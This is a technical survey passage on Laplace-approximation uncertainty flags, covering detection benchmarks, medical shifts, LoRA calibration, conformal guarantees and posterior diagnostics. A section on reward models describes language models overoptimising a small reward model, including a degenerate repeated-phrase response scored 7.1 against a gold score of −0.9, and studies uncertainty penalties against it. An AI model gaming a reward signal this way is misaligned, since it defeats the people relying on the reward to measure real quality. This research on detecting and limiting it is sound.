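In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ran them on images from other data sets. They tested two last-layer versions of the method, the default and another that had performed best when the data changed.

| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 |
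| Laplace, robust variant | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| Variational inference | 58.8% | 0.887 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |

The robust variant lowered average confidence by 20 percentage points but raised the AUROC by only 0.003, less than the reported error margin of 0.005. On handwritten digits, both Laplace versions had a slightly lower AUROC than the single network. The ensemble had the highest AUROC on both data sets, although it takes several times as long to train and run.

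A network's confidence can fall without separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones any better. Suppose a two-class network gives familiar slides a confidence of 0.99 and slides from an unfamiliar hospital 0.95. Halving all the raw scores changes these to 0.91 and 0.81. A flag that fires below 0.90 now catches the unfamiliar slides, which it missed before, but a threshold of 0.97 on the original network would have caught them too.

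Halving the scores is a case of temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number fitted to labelled validation data. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidences, so it can't change the AUROC. The Laplace approximation can change the order, because the variance of the score differs between inputs, but in these tests the effect was tiny. Lower confidence still helps when the threshold is based on how bad a mistake would be, because the probabilities then have to be right.

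### Images from a distant data set

Last-layer Laplace uses only the final features, so a version that covers all the weights might separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones better. The main obstacle is memory, and Sketched Lanczos uncertainty, a score from 2024, is one way to reduce how much is needed. It starts from the squared length of the gradient J(x), which measures how strongly the output for x depends on the weights, and subtracts the part that lies in directions the training data constrain. Storing each direction would normally take as much memory as the network itself, so the method compresses the directions with a random projection that nearly preserves lengths.

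The table gives AUROCs from its developers' tests. Each method could store at most three copies of the network's weights. Low-rank Laplace keeps only the few directions with the most curvature, and diagonal Laplace ignores interactions between weights. For ImageNet, the unfamiliar images came from classes the developers left out of training.

| Training data (weights) | Unfamiliar images | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Ensemble |
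|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (15,000) | Clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Clothing (40,000) | Digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 (200,000) | House numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 (200,000) | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (200 million) | Volcanoes | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | — |
| ImageNet (200 million) | Odometers | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 | — |

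The sketched score beat low-rank Laplace on seven of the eight left-out ImageNet classes, but the comparison used only one trained network. On the digit network, the sketched score had an AUROC below 0.5, because it rated clothing as less uncertain than digits about three times in four. This probably happened because a few directions can't capture everything the training data constrain. The score is then close to the squared length of J(x), which can be smaller for a strange image than for an ordinary one.

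The ensemble's AUROC of 0.46 on house numbers is far below the 0.85 that Izmailov and colleagues measured for an ensemble of 50 networks. The two experiments used different networks and ensemble sizes, so the AUROC from one setup poorly predicts the AUROC in another.

A related method, the projected posterior, samples weights only along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy (89.4%) and negative log-likelihood (0.422) were identical to the single network's. Restricting the samples this way avoids the underfitting that sampling often causes, but it doesn't improve predictions on familiar images. Last-layer Laplace had a slightly better negative log-likelihood, 0.406.

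Some detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data instead of using the posterior. Raina and Schmah compared both approaches on small training sets, using distances between vectors of raw scores. Their Bayesian networks use variational inference, so the results are only indirect evidence about the Laplace approximation, which they suggest as a next step. Each figure in the table is an average over four unfamiliar data sets. The class-aware distance is the distance to the closest class minus the average distance to the others. FPR is the false-positive rate at 95% detection.

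| Score | Network | Digits, 1,000 images: AUROC | FPR | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images: AUROC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Ordinary | 0.73 | 74% | 0.90 | 34% |
| Entropy | Bayesian | 0.92 | 30% | 0.91 | 33% |
| Distance | Ordinary | 0.85 | 44% | 0.82 | 42% |
| Distance | Bayesian | 0.87 | 41% | 0.81 | 39% |
| Class-aware distance | Ordinary | 0.87 | 45% | 0.90 | 32% |
| Class-aware distance | Bayesian | 0.94 | 20% | 0.91 | 30% |
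| Largest raw score | Ordinary | 0.50 | 87% | 0.91 | 33% |
| Largest raw score | Bayesian | 0.94 | 23% | 0.93 | 28% |

On digits, measuring distance on an ordinary network raised AUROC by more than half as much as making the network Bayesian did, without sampling 500 networks. Combining the two gave the best score. On CIFAR-10, plain distance did worse than entropy, and making the network Bayesian added at most about two points to any score. The specialised detector in the HMC study used distances between a network's internal features, which can be much more informative.

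The ordinary networks' results were also erratic. On characters from 50 alphabets, entropy had an AUROC of 0.15 after 500 training images, 0.86 after 1,000 and 0.72 after 5,000. More data should not make a detector's AUROC rise and fall this much, so the results may depend heavily on the particular training run.

### Small shifts, including medical images

Distinguishing digits from clothes is easier than the task most flags face. A hospital's model is more likely to receive a noisy image or one from a new scanner than a picture of clothing. Detection is much harder when the unfamiliar images resemble the training data. In the CIFAR-100 row of the sketched Lanczos table, no method scored above 0.54.

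Daxberger and colleagues tested gradual shifts by rotating digits and corrupting CIFAR-10 images. All the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than the single network on the altered images. The robust Laplace variant did best there, but had slightly worse calibration on ordinary images.

Daxberger and colleagues also fitted last-layer Laplace to existing models from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts between real data sources. One task is to find tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals. Others involve satellite images from different regions and years, and online comments about different demographic groups. Laplace was much better calibrated than the single network's raw confidence, especially on the shifted data, and was competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles. These results give little reason to prefer Laplace to temperature scaling for calibration alone. They show how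 well confidence matched accuracy on average but don't include a miss rate, so we can't tell how many misread slides a flag would have sent to a pathologist.

A second medical test comes from Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for Bayesian fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model, to answer yes-or-no questions about radiology images, then added increasing noise to the test images. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. With the heaviest noise, the ordinary fine-tuned model remained confident in its wrong answers, while Laplace and most of the other Bayesian methods had much higher entropy on theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

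An entropy-based flag is useful only if entropy is higher on mistakes than on correct answers. If it is equally high on both, the flag sends every case to the radiologist. This comparison covered only the mistakes, so it can't rule that out. Both medical tests used stored benchmark images, so neither measured what happens when clinicians act on the flags.

### Intervals for numerical predictions

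The natural test for a network that predicts a number is coverage, which means about 95% of the true values should fall inside its 95% intervals.

Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, approximate the predictive distribution directly, without using a Gaussian over the weights. To judge a possible answer for a new input, they add the input and answer to the training data and refit the model. They then use Laplace's formula to estimate the integral Z with and without the extra point. The ratio of the two estimates is the predictive density of that answer. A faster version keeps the original weights instead of refitting.

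The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for a simulated curve with varying noise and three of the eight real data sets.

| Data | Classical Laplace | New method with refitting | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated curve | 100% | 88–92% | 76% |
| Fuel economy of cars | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| House prices in Taiwan | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Blood tests for liver disorders | 91% | 74% | 49% |

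On seven of the eight real data sets, the classical 95% intervals contained every test value, and the 50% intervals contained between 87% and 100% of them. With intervals this wide, a flag based on width would send far too many cases to a human. The fast version had a better log-likelihood on those seven data sets, and Rodemann and colleagues conclude that their methods are better calibrated overall. But on the liver data, half of the true values fell outside the fast version's 95% intervals, so a flag that treats a narrow interval as a sign of safety would be dangerous there.

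The fast version can be overconfident because it ignores how far the extra observation would have moved the weights. It is hard to tell how overconfident it is on the simulated curve, because there were probably only 25 test points (every coverage figure is a multiple of 4%). A result of 19 hits out of 25 is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 55% to 91%. The liver result appears to be 34 hits out of 69, which is clearly too low.

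*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes a low-rank Laplace approximation that keeps the directions with the most curvature and uses coverage on held-out data to decide how many to keep. Keeping too few makes the predictions overconfident, because the directions with little curvature have the most variance. These directions also matter most for unfamiliar inputs, and held-out data from the original source can't show whether the approximation has kept enough of them.

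### Language models

Language models have billions of weights, so researchers usually apply the Laplace approximation to a small add-on called an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves an original weight matrix unchanged and adds BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian to A and B after fine-tuning and makes linearised predictions.

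Different values of B and A can give the same product BA, just as different weights can give the same function in the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x. Rotating the eight columns of B, with a matching rotation of the rows of A, changes neither BA nor the density of the usual Gaussian prior. For each adapted matrix, a peak of the posterior therefore typically lies on a 28-dimensional surface of equally high peaks, so the posterior lacks the unique maximum that Kasprzak and colleagues assume. As with other networks, a guarantee could cover only the linearised model.

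Samplawski and colleagues tested adapters on the Qwen3 family of language models. The table gives the expected calibration error on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. BLoB is a variational method that learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning.

| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.168 | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
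| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 0.118 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.050 | 0.159 | 0.317 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

Laplace-LoRA greatly improved calibration on the smallest model but made it much worse on the largest. With Laplace-LoRA, the largest model answered 94.7% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence can explain little of its calibration error of 0.317. Most of the error must come from underconfidence, with average confidence between about 0.63 and 0.74. A flag that sends answers with confidence below 0.90 to a human would probably send many correct ones.

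These results may not show the method at its best. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation, and those settings may not suit the newer models. Samplawski also developed ScalaBL, one of the competing methods. Results also varied between data sets. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, Laplace-LoRA cut the 1.7-billion-weight model's calibration error from 0.105 to 0.049.

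The usual benchmarks are a weak test of fine-tuning. On the harder ARC-Challenge set, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the Bayesian methods were mostly recalibrating the model's confidence on questions it could already answer. Samplawski and colleagues therefore added tasks with more to learn, such as predicting the output of a logic circuit, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%.

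Bayesian fine-tuning seems most useful when data are scarce, which fits the pattern that Raina and Schmah found with images. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated with small training sets, but the advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew from 160 to about 10,000. Laplace-LoRA, however, has difficulty with small data sets. When model uncertainty was used to choose new examples for labelling, ten at a time, Laplace-LoRA was the only Bayesian method that didn't improve the log-likelihood. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

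Memory is a further problem. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that even the Kronecker factors are so large that Laplace-LoRA has to compress them again, and that each prediction requires a backward pass through the model. An engineer running a large model for many users may find the repeated backward passes harder to accept than the one-off work of fitting the Gaussian.

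Newer methods often replace the Laplace approximation. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a method based on Gaussian processes and report cutting calibration error by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Training takes about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary LoRA. In the ARC-Easy table, temperature scaling alone cut the error by 54% to 74%. Work on Laplace also continues. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Laplace-style curvature to a fixed model without training an adapter.

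Ensembles may become more informative as language models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the loss that more data or a larger model could remove into a visible part, which shows up as disagreement between ensemble members, and an invisible part, which does not. The invisible part shrinks faster with scale. For example, if the two parts start out equal, and a tenfold increase in scale halves the visible part and cuts the invisible part to a quarter, the visible share rises from one half to two thirds. Estimating this share requires knowing how much loss cannot be removed, which is itself uncertain. The result also concerns average loss, while a safety flag depends on the members disagreeing on the unusual inputs they get wrong.

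### Reward models and inputs that look good by selection

None of these tests used inputs chosen for their ability to fool the model. Reward models, which are networks that learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses, work under harsher conditions. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the response it keeps is increasingly likely to be one whose score is wrong.

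*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from a language model trained too long against a small reward model. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, the language model produced a long string of repeated phrases about ensuring quality. The small reward model scored this response 7.1, while a much larger "gold" reward model scored it −0.9.

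Their remedy is to apply Laplace-LoRA to the reward model and subtract k times the variance from each score. Suppose one response scores 3.5 with a variance of 1.5, and another scores 3.0 with a variance of 0.2. With k = 1, the penalised scores are 2.0 and 2.8, so the system keeps the second response.

Yang and colleagues tested an uncertainty penalty using a reward model with 70 million weights and a language model with 1.4 billion. The language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without the penalty, the gold score of the selected responses eventually fell as the number of responses to choose from increased. The penalty considerably reduced this decline. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each member improved the results further.

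This is some of the most encouraging evidence for a Laplace-based score, because the variance helped where the selection process was finding the model's errors. However, the gold scores came from another model with seven billion weights, which had also supplied the training labels, so the test didn't measure human approval directly. The penalty also has to be strong enough to discourage errors without rejecting good but unusual responses, and outside a simulation there are no gold scores for choosing k.

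Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward model because it trains the language model itself to score well. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that averaging an ensemble's rewards did not prevent overoptimisation on a summarisation task, but penalising disagreement among the ensemble's members eliminated it. The penalty may also have kept the language model from exploring good responses unlike those in the training data. Later work has also moved towards other Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses a variational model that infers preferences from a few examples.

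A deliberate adversary is a harder case than best-of-n sampling, which selects for high reward but doesn't adapt to the flag. Laplace Redux, Bayesian Adaptation Gym, and Raina and Schmah's experiments don't include an adversary, and their results don't carry over to one, because an average over random inputs doesn't limit the error on the worst input. If a flag misses 5% of bad inputs and attempts are independent, someone who tries 45 bad inputs has a 90% chance of getting at least one past it. An adversary also has a reason to look for wrong outputs that depend only on well-constrained weights. A Laplace-based flag can miss these outputs, and they may be rare in a random test set.

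### What the scores hide

A flag with a higher AUROC can do worse at the threshold in use. When Raina and Schmah tested their CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers, the Bayesian network's largest raw score had a higher AUROC than its class-aware distance, 0.930 against 0.922. But at 95% detection, the raw score also had a higher false-positive rate, 27.7% against 24.9%. In a queue with 9,900 ordinary images, using the distance instead would send about 280 fewer of them to the human reviewer. On CIFAR-100, mutual information had a lower AUROC than an ordinary network's entropy, 0.78 against 0.83, but both had a false-positive rate of 54.2%.

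Even the false-positive rate at 95% detection assumes knowledge that an engineer lacks, because setting the threshold requires a sample of the unfamiliar inputs. With 1,000 training digits, the Bayesian class-aware distance flagged 0.6% of ordinary digits when the threshold was set to catch 95% of characters from 50 alphabets, but 32% when it was set to catch 95% of letters in unusual fonts. A threshold set on the alphabet characters would have missed many more of the unusual-font letters. An engineer can fix the share of false alarms using ordinary data alone, but the miss rate then depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up.

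Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence, which causes misses, from underconfidence, which causes false alarms. Published figures can also be wrong. For a single network on handwritten digits, the results published with the projected posterior include an accuracy of 97.7%, an average confidence of 98.1% and an expected calibration error of 0.787. Under the standard definition, the calibration error can't exceed the error rate plus the average shortfall of confidence from 100%, which is 0.023 + 0.019 = 0.042 here. The other methods in that comparison have similarly impossible values, so its calibration column can't show which method is best.

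Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Daxberger and colleagues note that some researchers use out-of-distribution data to choose the prior variance, as Kristiadi and colleagues did with random noise. A variance tuned on one kind of unfamiliar input may work well on similar inputs and poorly on others. The same concern applies, less strongly, to Daxberger and colleagues' robust variant, which they picked after comparing many variants on shifted versions of the same standard image sets. In a fairer test, researchers would fix the prior, the variant and the threshold before seeing the unfamiliar data.

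## Checks on the flag that need no assumption about the posterior

An engineer can test a Laplace-based flag without knowing whether the posterior is log-concave, or even whether the Gaussian resembles the posterior. The simplest test counts how often the flag misses labelled cases, without assuming that the uncertainty score is reliable. Other checks compare the Gaussian with the posterior by evaluating the posterior density at random draws.

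### Counting misses

Suppose a flag with a fixed threshold catches all 300 misread slides in a test set that was not used for training or tuning. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. This is 5% when p is 0.99%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. One miss would raise the limit to 1.6%, and three to 2.6%.

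This calculation makes assumptions about the data, though not about the network or its posterior. If the 300 slides come from only ten patients, and slides from the same patient tend to be caught or missed together, the test set is closer to ten independent cases than to 300. With no misses in ten independent cases, the limit is 26%.

The engineer also has to choose the threshold before looking at the test set. If they try 20 thresholds and keep one that misses nothing, the result is more likely to be luck. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 20 corrects for this, but doubles the upper limit on the miss rate to about 2%.

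Collecting the cases takes the most work. If the network misreads 2% of slides, a pathologist has to label about 15,000 to find 300 errors. Even then, a rare but dangerous tumour type can be missing from the sample. A type that accounts for 0.5% of the errors would be absent from 300 cases 22% of the time, and the flag could then get a perfect result even if it misses every error of that type.

A flag that sends every slide to the pathologist has no misses, so the engineer also needs to count false alarms on correctly read slides. A better uncertainty score helps reduce these false alarms.

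### Conformal prediction with a Laplace score

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the threshold as well as to justify it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, applied it to last-layer Laplace for networks that predict a number. Their network predicts a mean μ(x) and a noise variance h²(x) for each input. With features φ(x) and a last-layer Laplace covariance Σ, the total variance is

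v(x) = h²(x) + φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network, freeze it and compute Σ from the training data.
2. For each of n separate calibration examples, divide the size of the prediction error by √v(x).
3. Sort these scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the engineer will accept.
4. For a new input, report the interval μ(x) ± q√v(x).

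With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q, in which case the interval contains the true value. With fewer than nine calibration examples, the position in step 3 exceeds n, and the interval must be infinitely wide.

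This argument holds even if the Laplace approximation is badly wrong. If v(x) is 100 times too small everywhere, all the scores are ten times too large, so q is also ten times too large and the intervals do not change. If v(x) is too small for some inputs and too large for others, the intervals have the wrong relative widths, but the overall coverage still holds.

The argument requires exchangeability, which *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) defines to mean that the joint distribution of the examples stays the same when their order changes. Independent examples from one source meet this condition. Only the calibration and new examples have to be exchangeable, so a network trained at one hospital can get a valid guarantee at another if the engineer calibrates it on labelled slides from the second hospital.

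Conformal intervals can differ greatly from uncalibrated Laplace intervals. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) compares linearised Laplace intervals with conformal intervals scaled by the same kind of Laplace variance. The table also includes conformal intervals of constant width.

| Data | Target coverage | Laplace alone | Conformal with Laplace | Average width, constant | Average width, with Laplace |
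|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts | 99% | 93.9% | 99.2% | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Bike sharing | 99% | 96.8% | 99.0% | 325 | 254 |
| Proteins | 99% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 26.2 | 24.0 |
| Facebook | 90% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 16.4 | 16.3 |

Without calibration, the Laplace intervals on the yacht data missed about 6% of the true values instead of the intended 1%. Calibration fixed this but used half of the training data. The Laplace variance made the intervals 28% narrower on average than constant-width ones.

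Full conformal prediction avoids the split, but it requires retraining the network for every new input and every possible answer. Tailor and colleagues approximate the retraining with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which amounts to applying conformal prediction to linearised Laplace. The approximation no longer guarantees coverage, and its 90% intervals covered only 87.5% of the values in the protein data.

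The Laplace approximation may add little if the network already predicts its own noise. Across eight real data sets, adding the Laplace term narrowed Kim and colleagues' intervals by only 1.3%.

### What "on average" allows

The conformal guarantee holds on average over inputs, so high coverage on common inputs can offset low coverage on rare ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a region with few training examples. Constant-width conformal intervals covered 89.9% of values overall but only 84.0% in that region. Their own method covered 89.9% both overall and in the region. Without the Laplace term, it covered 90.2% of values in the region, so most of the improvement came from the predicted noise. The conformal guarantee does not apply to any of these figures for the region.

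A flag needs a version for decisions instead of intervals. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) describes the standard method, conformal risk control, which limits the expected value of a loss. Let the flag fire when the confidence is below λ, and let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if the network misreads calibration slide i and the flag does not fire, and 0 otherwise. The engineer picks the smallest λ for which

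(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst outcome on the next slide, an unflagged error. With 999 calibration slides and α = 0.01, the flag may miss at most nine errors. The expected loss on the next slide, which is the chance of an unflagged error, is then at most 1%.

If the network misreads 2% of slides and 1% of all slides are unflagged errors, the flag's miss rate is 50%, not 1%. To limit the miss rate, the engineer can calibrate the threshold on misread slides only. With 299 of these slides and α = 0.01, the threshold can leave up to two of them unflagged.

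This limit is also an average over calibration sets. If the scores have no ties, the true miss rate exceeds 1% for 42% of the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and lower rates for the others keep the average within the limit. For the threshold actually in use, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most about 2.1%. A safety case should therefore state which kind of limit it uses.

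Standard conformal risk control also needs a loss that never rises when the flag fires more often. The error rate among unflagged slides can rise. If 100 unflagged slides include five errors and a stricter threshold flags 20 of the correct ones, the error rate goes from 5% to 6.25%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses, and proves a limit that holds if the algorithm is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the data change its choice only slightly. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) directly addresses the error rate among accepted inputs, but its theory does not cover inputs from a changed source.

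### When the inputs change

Exchangeability fails for the inputs that a novelty flag is supposed to catch. Slides from an unfamiliar hospital differ from the calibration slides, so their scores are not equally likely to fall at every rank among the calibration scores. Suppose the certified miss rate is 1%, but 5% of the misread slides come from a hospital that was absent from calibration. If the flag misses all of those, the overall miss rate is about 6%. A last-layer Laplace score does not prevent this, because it can stay low for a severely shifted input, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

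Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee when the engineer knows how the inputs have changed and the relation between image and diagnosis has stayed the same. It weights each calibration example by how many times as common such inputs are in the new setting as in the calibration data. For example, if an old scanner produced 5% of 1,000 calibration slides but produces 50% of the slides at a new hospital, those slides get a weight of 10 and the others about 0.53. The 1,000 weighted slides then carry about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones.

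Recent work has extended this idea to more kinds of risk:

- *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers losses that can rise as the flag fires more often. It warns that large weights may require more calibration data, and that capping them generally introduces bias.
- *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) lets an engineer keep adding calibration data and rely on the guarantee at every stage, but its extension to changed inputs takes the weights as given.
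- *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies when the change comes from an AI agent's own new behaviour. The agent's action probabilities are known, so the weights are too. If the agent's surroundings also change, the method may need recalibration.

None of these methods helps with an unforeseen kind of input. If no calibration slide resembles the new slides, there are none to weight more heavily. An engineer could calibrate on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs, but collecting them requires knowing about those inputs in advance.

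The alternative is to watch for failures after deployment, although some patients would already have received a wrong diagnosis by the time an alarm went off. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) takes this approach and notes that guarantees for changing data generally either hold only in the long run or allow some deviation from the target. Monitoring needs fresh labels, so a pathologist has to read a random sample of the slides the flag let through as well as the flagged ones. With 30 newly labelled errors, an alarm set to go off at two or more misses would do so 82% of the time if the miss rate had risen to 10%, and 4% of the time if it were still 1%.

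### Importance sampling from the Gaussian

Importance sampling checks the approximation instead of the flag. The engineer draws weight settings from the Laplace Gaussian g and computes for each one the ratio

r(θ) = exp(−L(θ)) / g(θ)

where L is the negative log posterior up to a constant. The unknown constant Z multiplies every ratio by the same amount, so it doesn't matter. If the Gaussian matches the posterior, all the ratios are equal. If a few draws have much larger ratios than the rest, the Gaussian gives too little probability to the places where they landed.

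The effective sample size, (Σr)² / Σr², measures how even the ratios are. It is 4 for four draws with equal ratios, and about 1.06 for four draws with ratios of 97, 1, 1 and 1. Egéa and colleagues show that, for their multi-modal mixture, the effective sample size approaches the number of draws as data accumulate, if all the peaks are known.

A sample can look reliable because it happens to contain none of the rare draws with huge ratios. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ratios, 300 of them for a sample of 10,000. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. They recommend trusting the results when k̂ is below 0.7, or below a stricter limit for samples smaller than about 2,000. As a rule of thumb, a reliable estimate takes 10^(1/(1−k)) draws, which is 100 for k = 0.5, about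 2,200 for k = 0.7 and ten billion for k = 0.9.

When k̂ is low, the engineer can also improve the flag by weighting each sampled network's prediction by its ratio. The weighted average estimates the exact posterior's prediction and so corrects errors such as the skew in the coin example.

This check is good at finding practical mistakes. In the earlier one-weight classifier, an engineer changed the prior precision α from 25 to 1 without retraining, which left the Gaussian far from the new peak. The ratio changes by a factor of about 100,000 per standard deviation, so almost all the weight would fall on a single draw. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) found that the effective sample size also reveals non-Gaussian shapes. In a model with tanh outputs, the effective sample size dropped sharply where the tanh levelled off and gave the posterior a flat shoulder.

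A poor result doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong. In the network f(x) = w₁w₂x, many draws from the Gaussian fall outside the curved region of high posterior density and get almost no weight, yet the linearised prediction has nearly the right mean and spread. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) also cautions that an approximation with a large k̂ is not necessarily useless.

### Millions of dimensions

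Small mismatches in each direction multiply when there are many directions. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a Student's t distribution to approximate a Gaussian with the same variances. In 128 dimensions, only a few draws had more than negligible weight.

*Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* applied a Laplace approximation to 30,012 test answers by 400 students. The model had 500 unknown abilities and question difficulties. The posterior for each was very close to Gaussian, but the effective sample size was only 10% of the number of draws. The estimate of interest, the average ability, still agreed with a long sampling run to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

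If the effective share of draws kept falling at that rate, a last layer with 5,130 weights would need about 18 billion draws to yield one effective draw. For the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, that number would have about 22,000 digits. An importance-sampling check on a whole network would therefore fail whether the approximation was good or bad.

Computing the ratios also takes a lot of computation, because each one requires the loss on the entire training set. With 4,000 draws and 50,000 images, that is 200 million network evaluations. If the approximation covers only the last layer, the engineer can store the features once and reuse them, so the limit is the number of dimensions instead.

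*A probabilistic diagnostic for Laplace approximations* (2024) instead evaluates the integrand at chosen points and tests whether its shape is close enough to a Gaussian for Laplace's estimate of the integral to be credible. High dimensions are a problem here too, because most of the probability can lie far from the informative points, and a single non-Gaussian direction can affect the result disproportionately.

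### Kernel Stein discrepancies

A kernel Stein discrepancy compares a set of draws with the posterior using the slope of the log posterior density, s(θ), which also doesn't depend on Z. If the draws come from the posterior of a single weight, the average of s(θ)f(θ) + f′(θ) is zero for any suitable test function f. The discrepancy is the largest deviation of their average from zero over a large family of test functions, which can be computed with a formula called a kernel, without trying the functions one by one.

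For example, if the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope is −θ. With f(θ) = θ, the expression becomes 1 − θ², which averages zero under the posterior. If the draws come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the average is 0.75 instead of zero, because the approximation is too narrow.

Even this check needs some assumptions before a discrepancy near zero counts as evidence of a good fit. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) proves that a vanishing discrepancy implies convergence to the target if the target's tails fall off much like a Gaussian's, or if the user adapts the method to heavier tails. Common kernels can still miss errors in the variance, and the paper presents kernels that detect them. It adds that the choice of kernel matters particularly in high dimensions. Kasprzak and colleagues point out that their bounds need no particular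 tail condition.

### Why draws around one peak cannot reveal another

Like Dehaene's variance check, these diagnostics can't detect a distant second peak. If the Gaussian perfectly matches one of two equal peaks, all the ratios are equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum and k̂ gives no warning. The slopes match too, so the Stein discrepancy is close to zero.

In principle, enough draws would reach the other peak. Vehtari and colleagues cite results that put the required number at roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the posterior. For two equal Gaussian peaks 20 standard deviations apart, that is about 10⁴³ draws.

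No formula can solve this problem using the same draws. A posterior with one peak and a posterior with a second peak far away can have practically the same slopes and relative densities at every point the engineer evaluates, so any check that uses only those values gives the same answer for both. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* warns of the same danger in its own method, where an optimiser that converges to the wrong peak gives an incorrect result "with no obvious warning sign".

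Even when the draws cover both peaks, a Stein discrepancy barely depends on how much probability each peak holds if the peaks are far apart. *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) calls this "mode proportion blindness". It matters here because a flag's decision can depend on those shares.

Partial remedies move the draws or change the discrepancy. *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023) applies random jumps to both the draws and the target before comparing them, and one version found missing peaks that the other tests did not detect. The jumps must be able to reach the missing peak, which is hard to arrange in a million dimensions. *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a weighted discrepancy to correct the proportions of the peaks.

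### Which evidence applies to a new slide

| Evidence | Main assumption | What it establishes | What it means for one new slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about the posterior | One dominant peak, enough data and control of the tails | The Gaussian is close to the posterior | The computed confidence is close to the exact posterior's, however unusual the slide |
| Held-out certificate | Test cases come from the same source as future ones | The miss rate is low, on average or with a stated confidence | The slide belongs to a group with few misses, if it comes from that source |
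| Diagnostic | The draws reach every important region | A bad result shows a poor fit, and a good one shows no detected problem | Nothing about whether the diagnosis is right |

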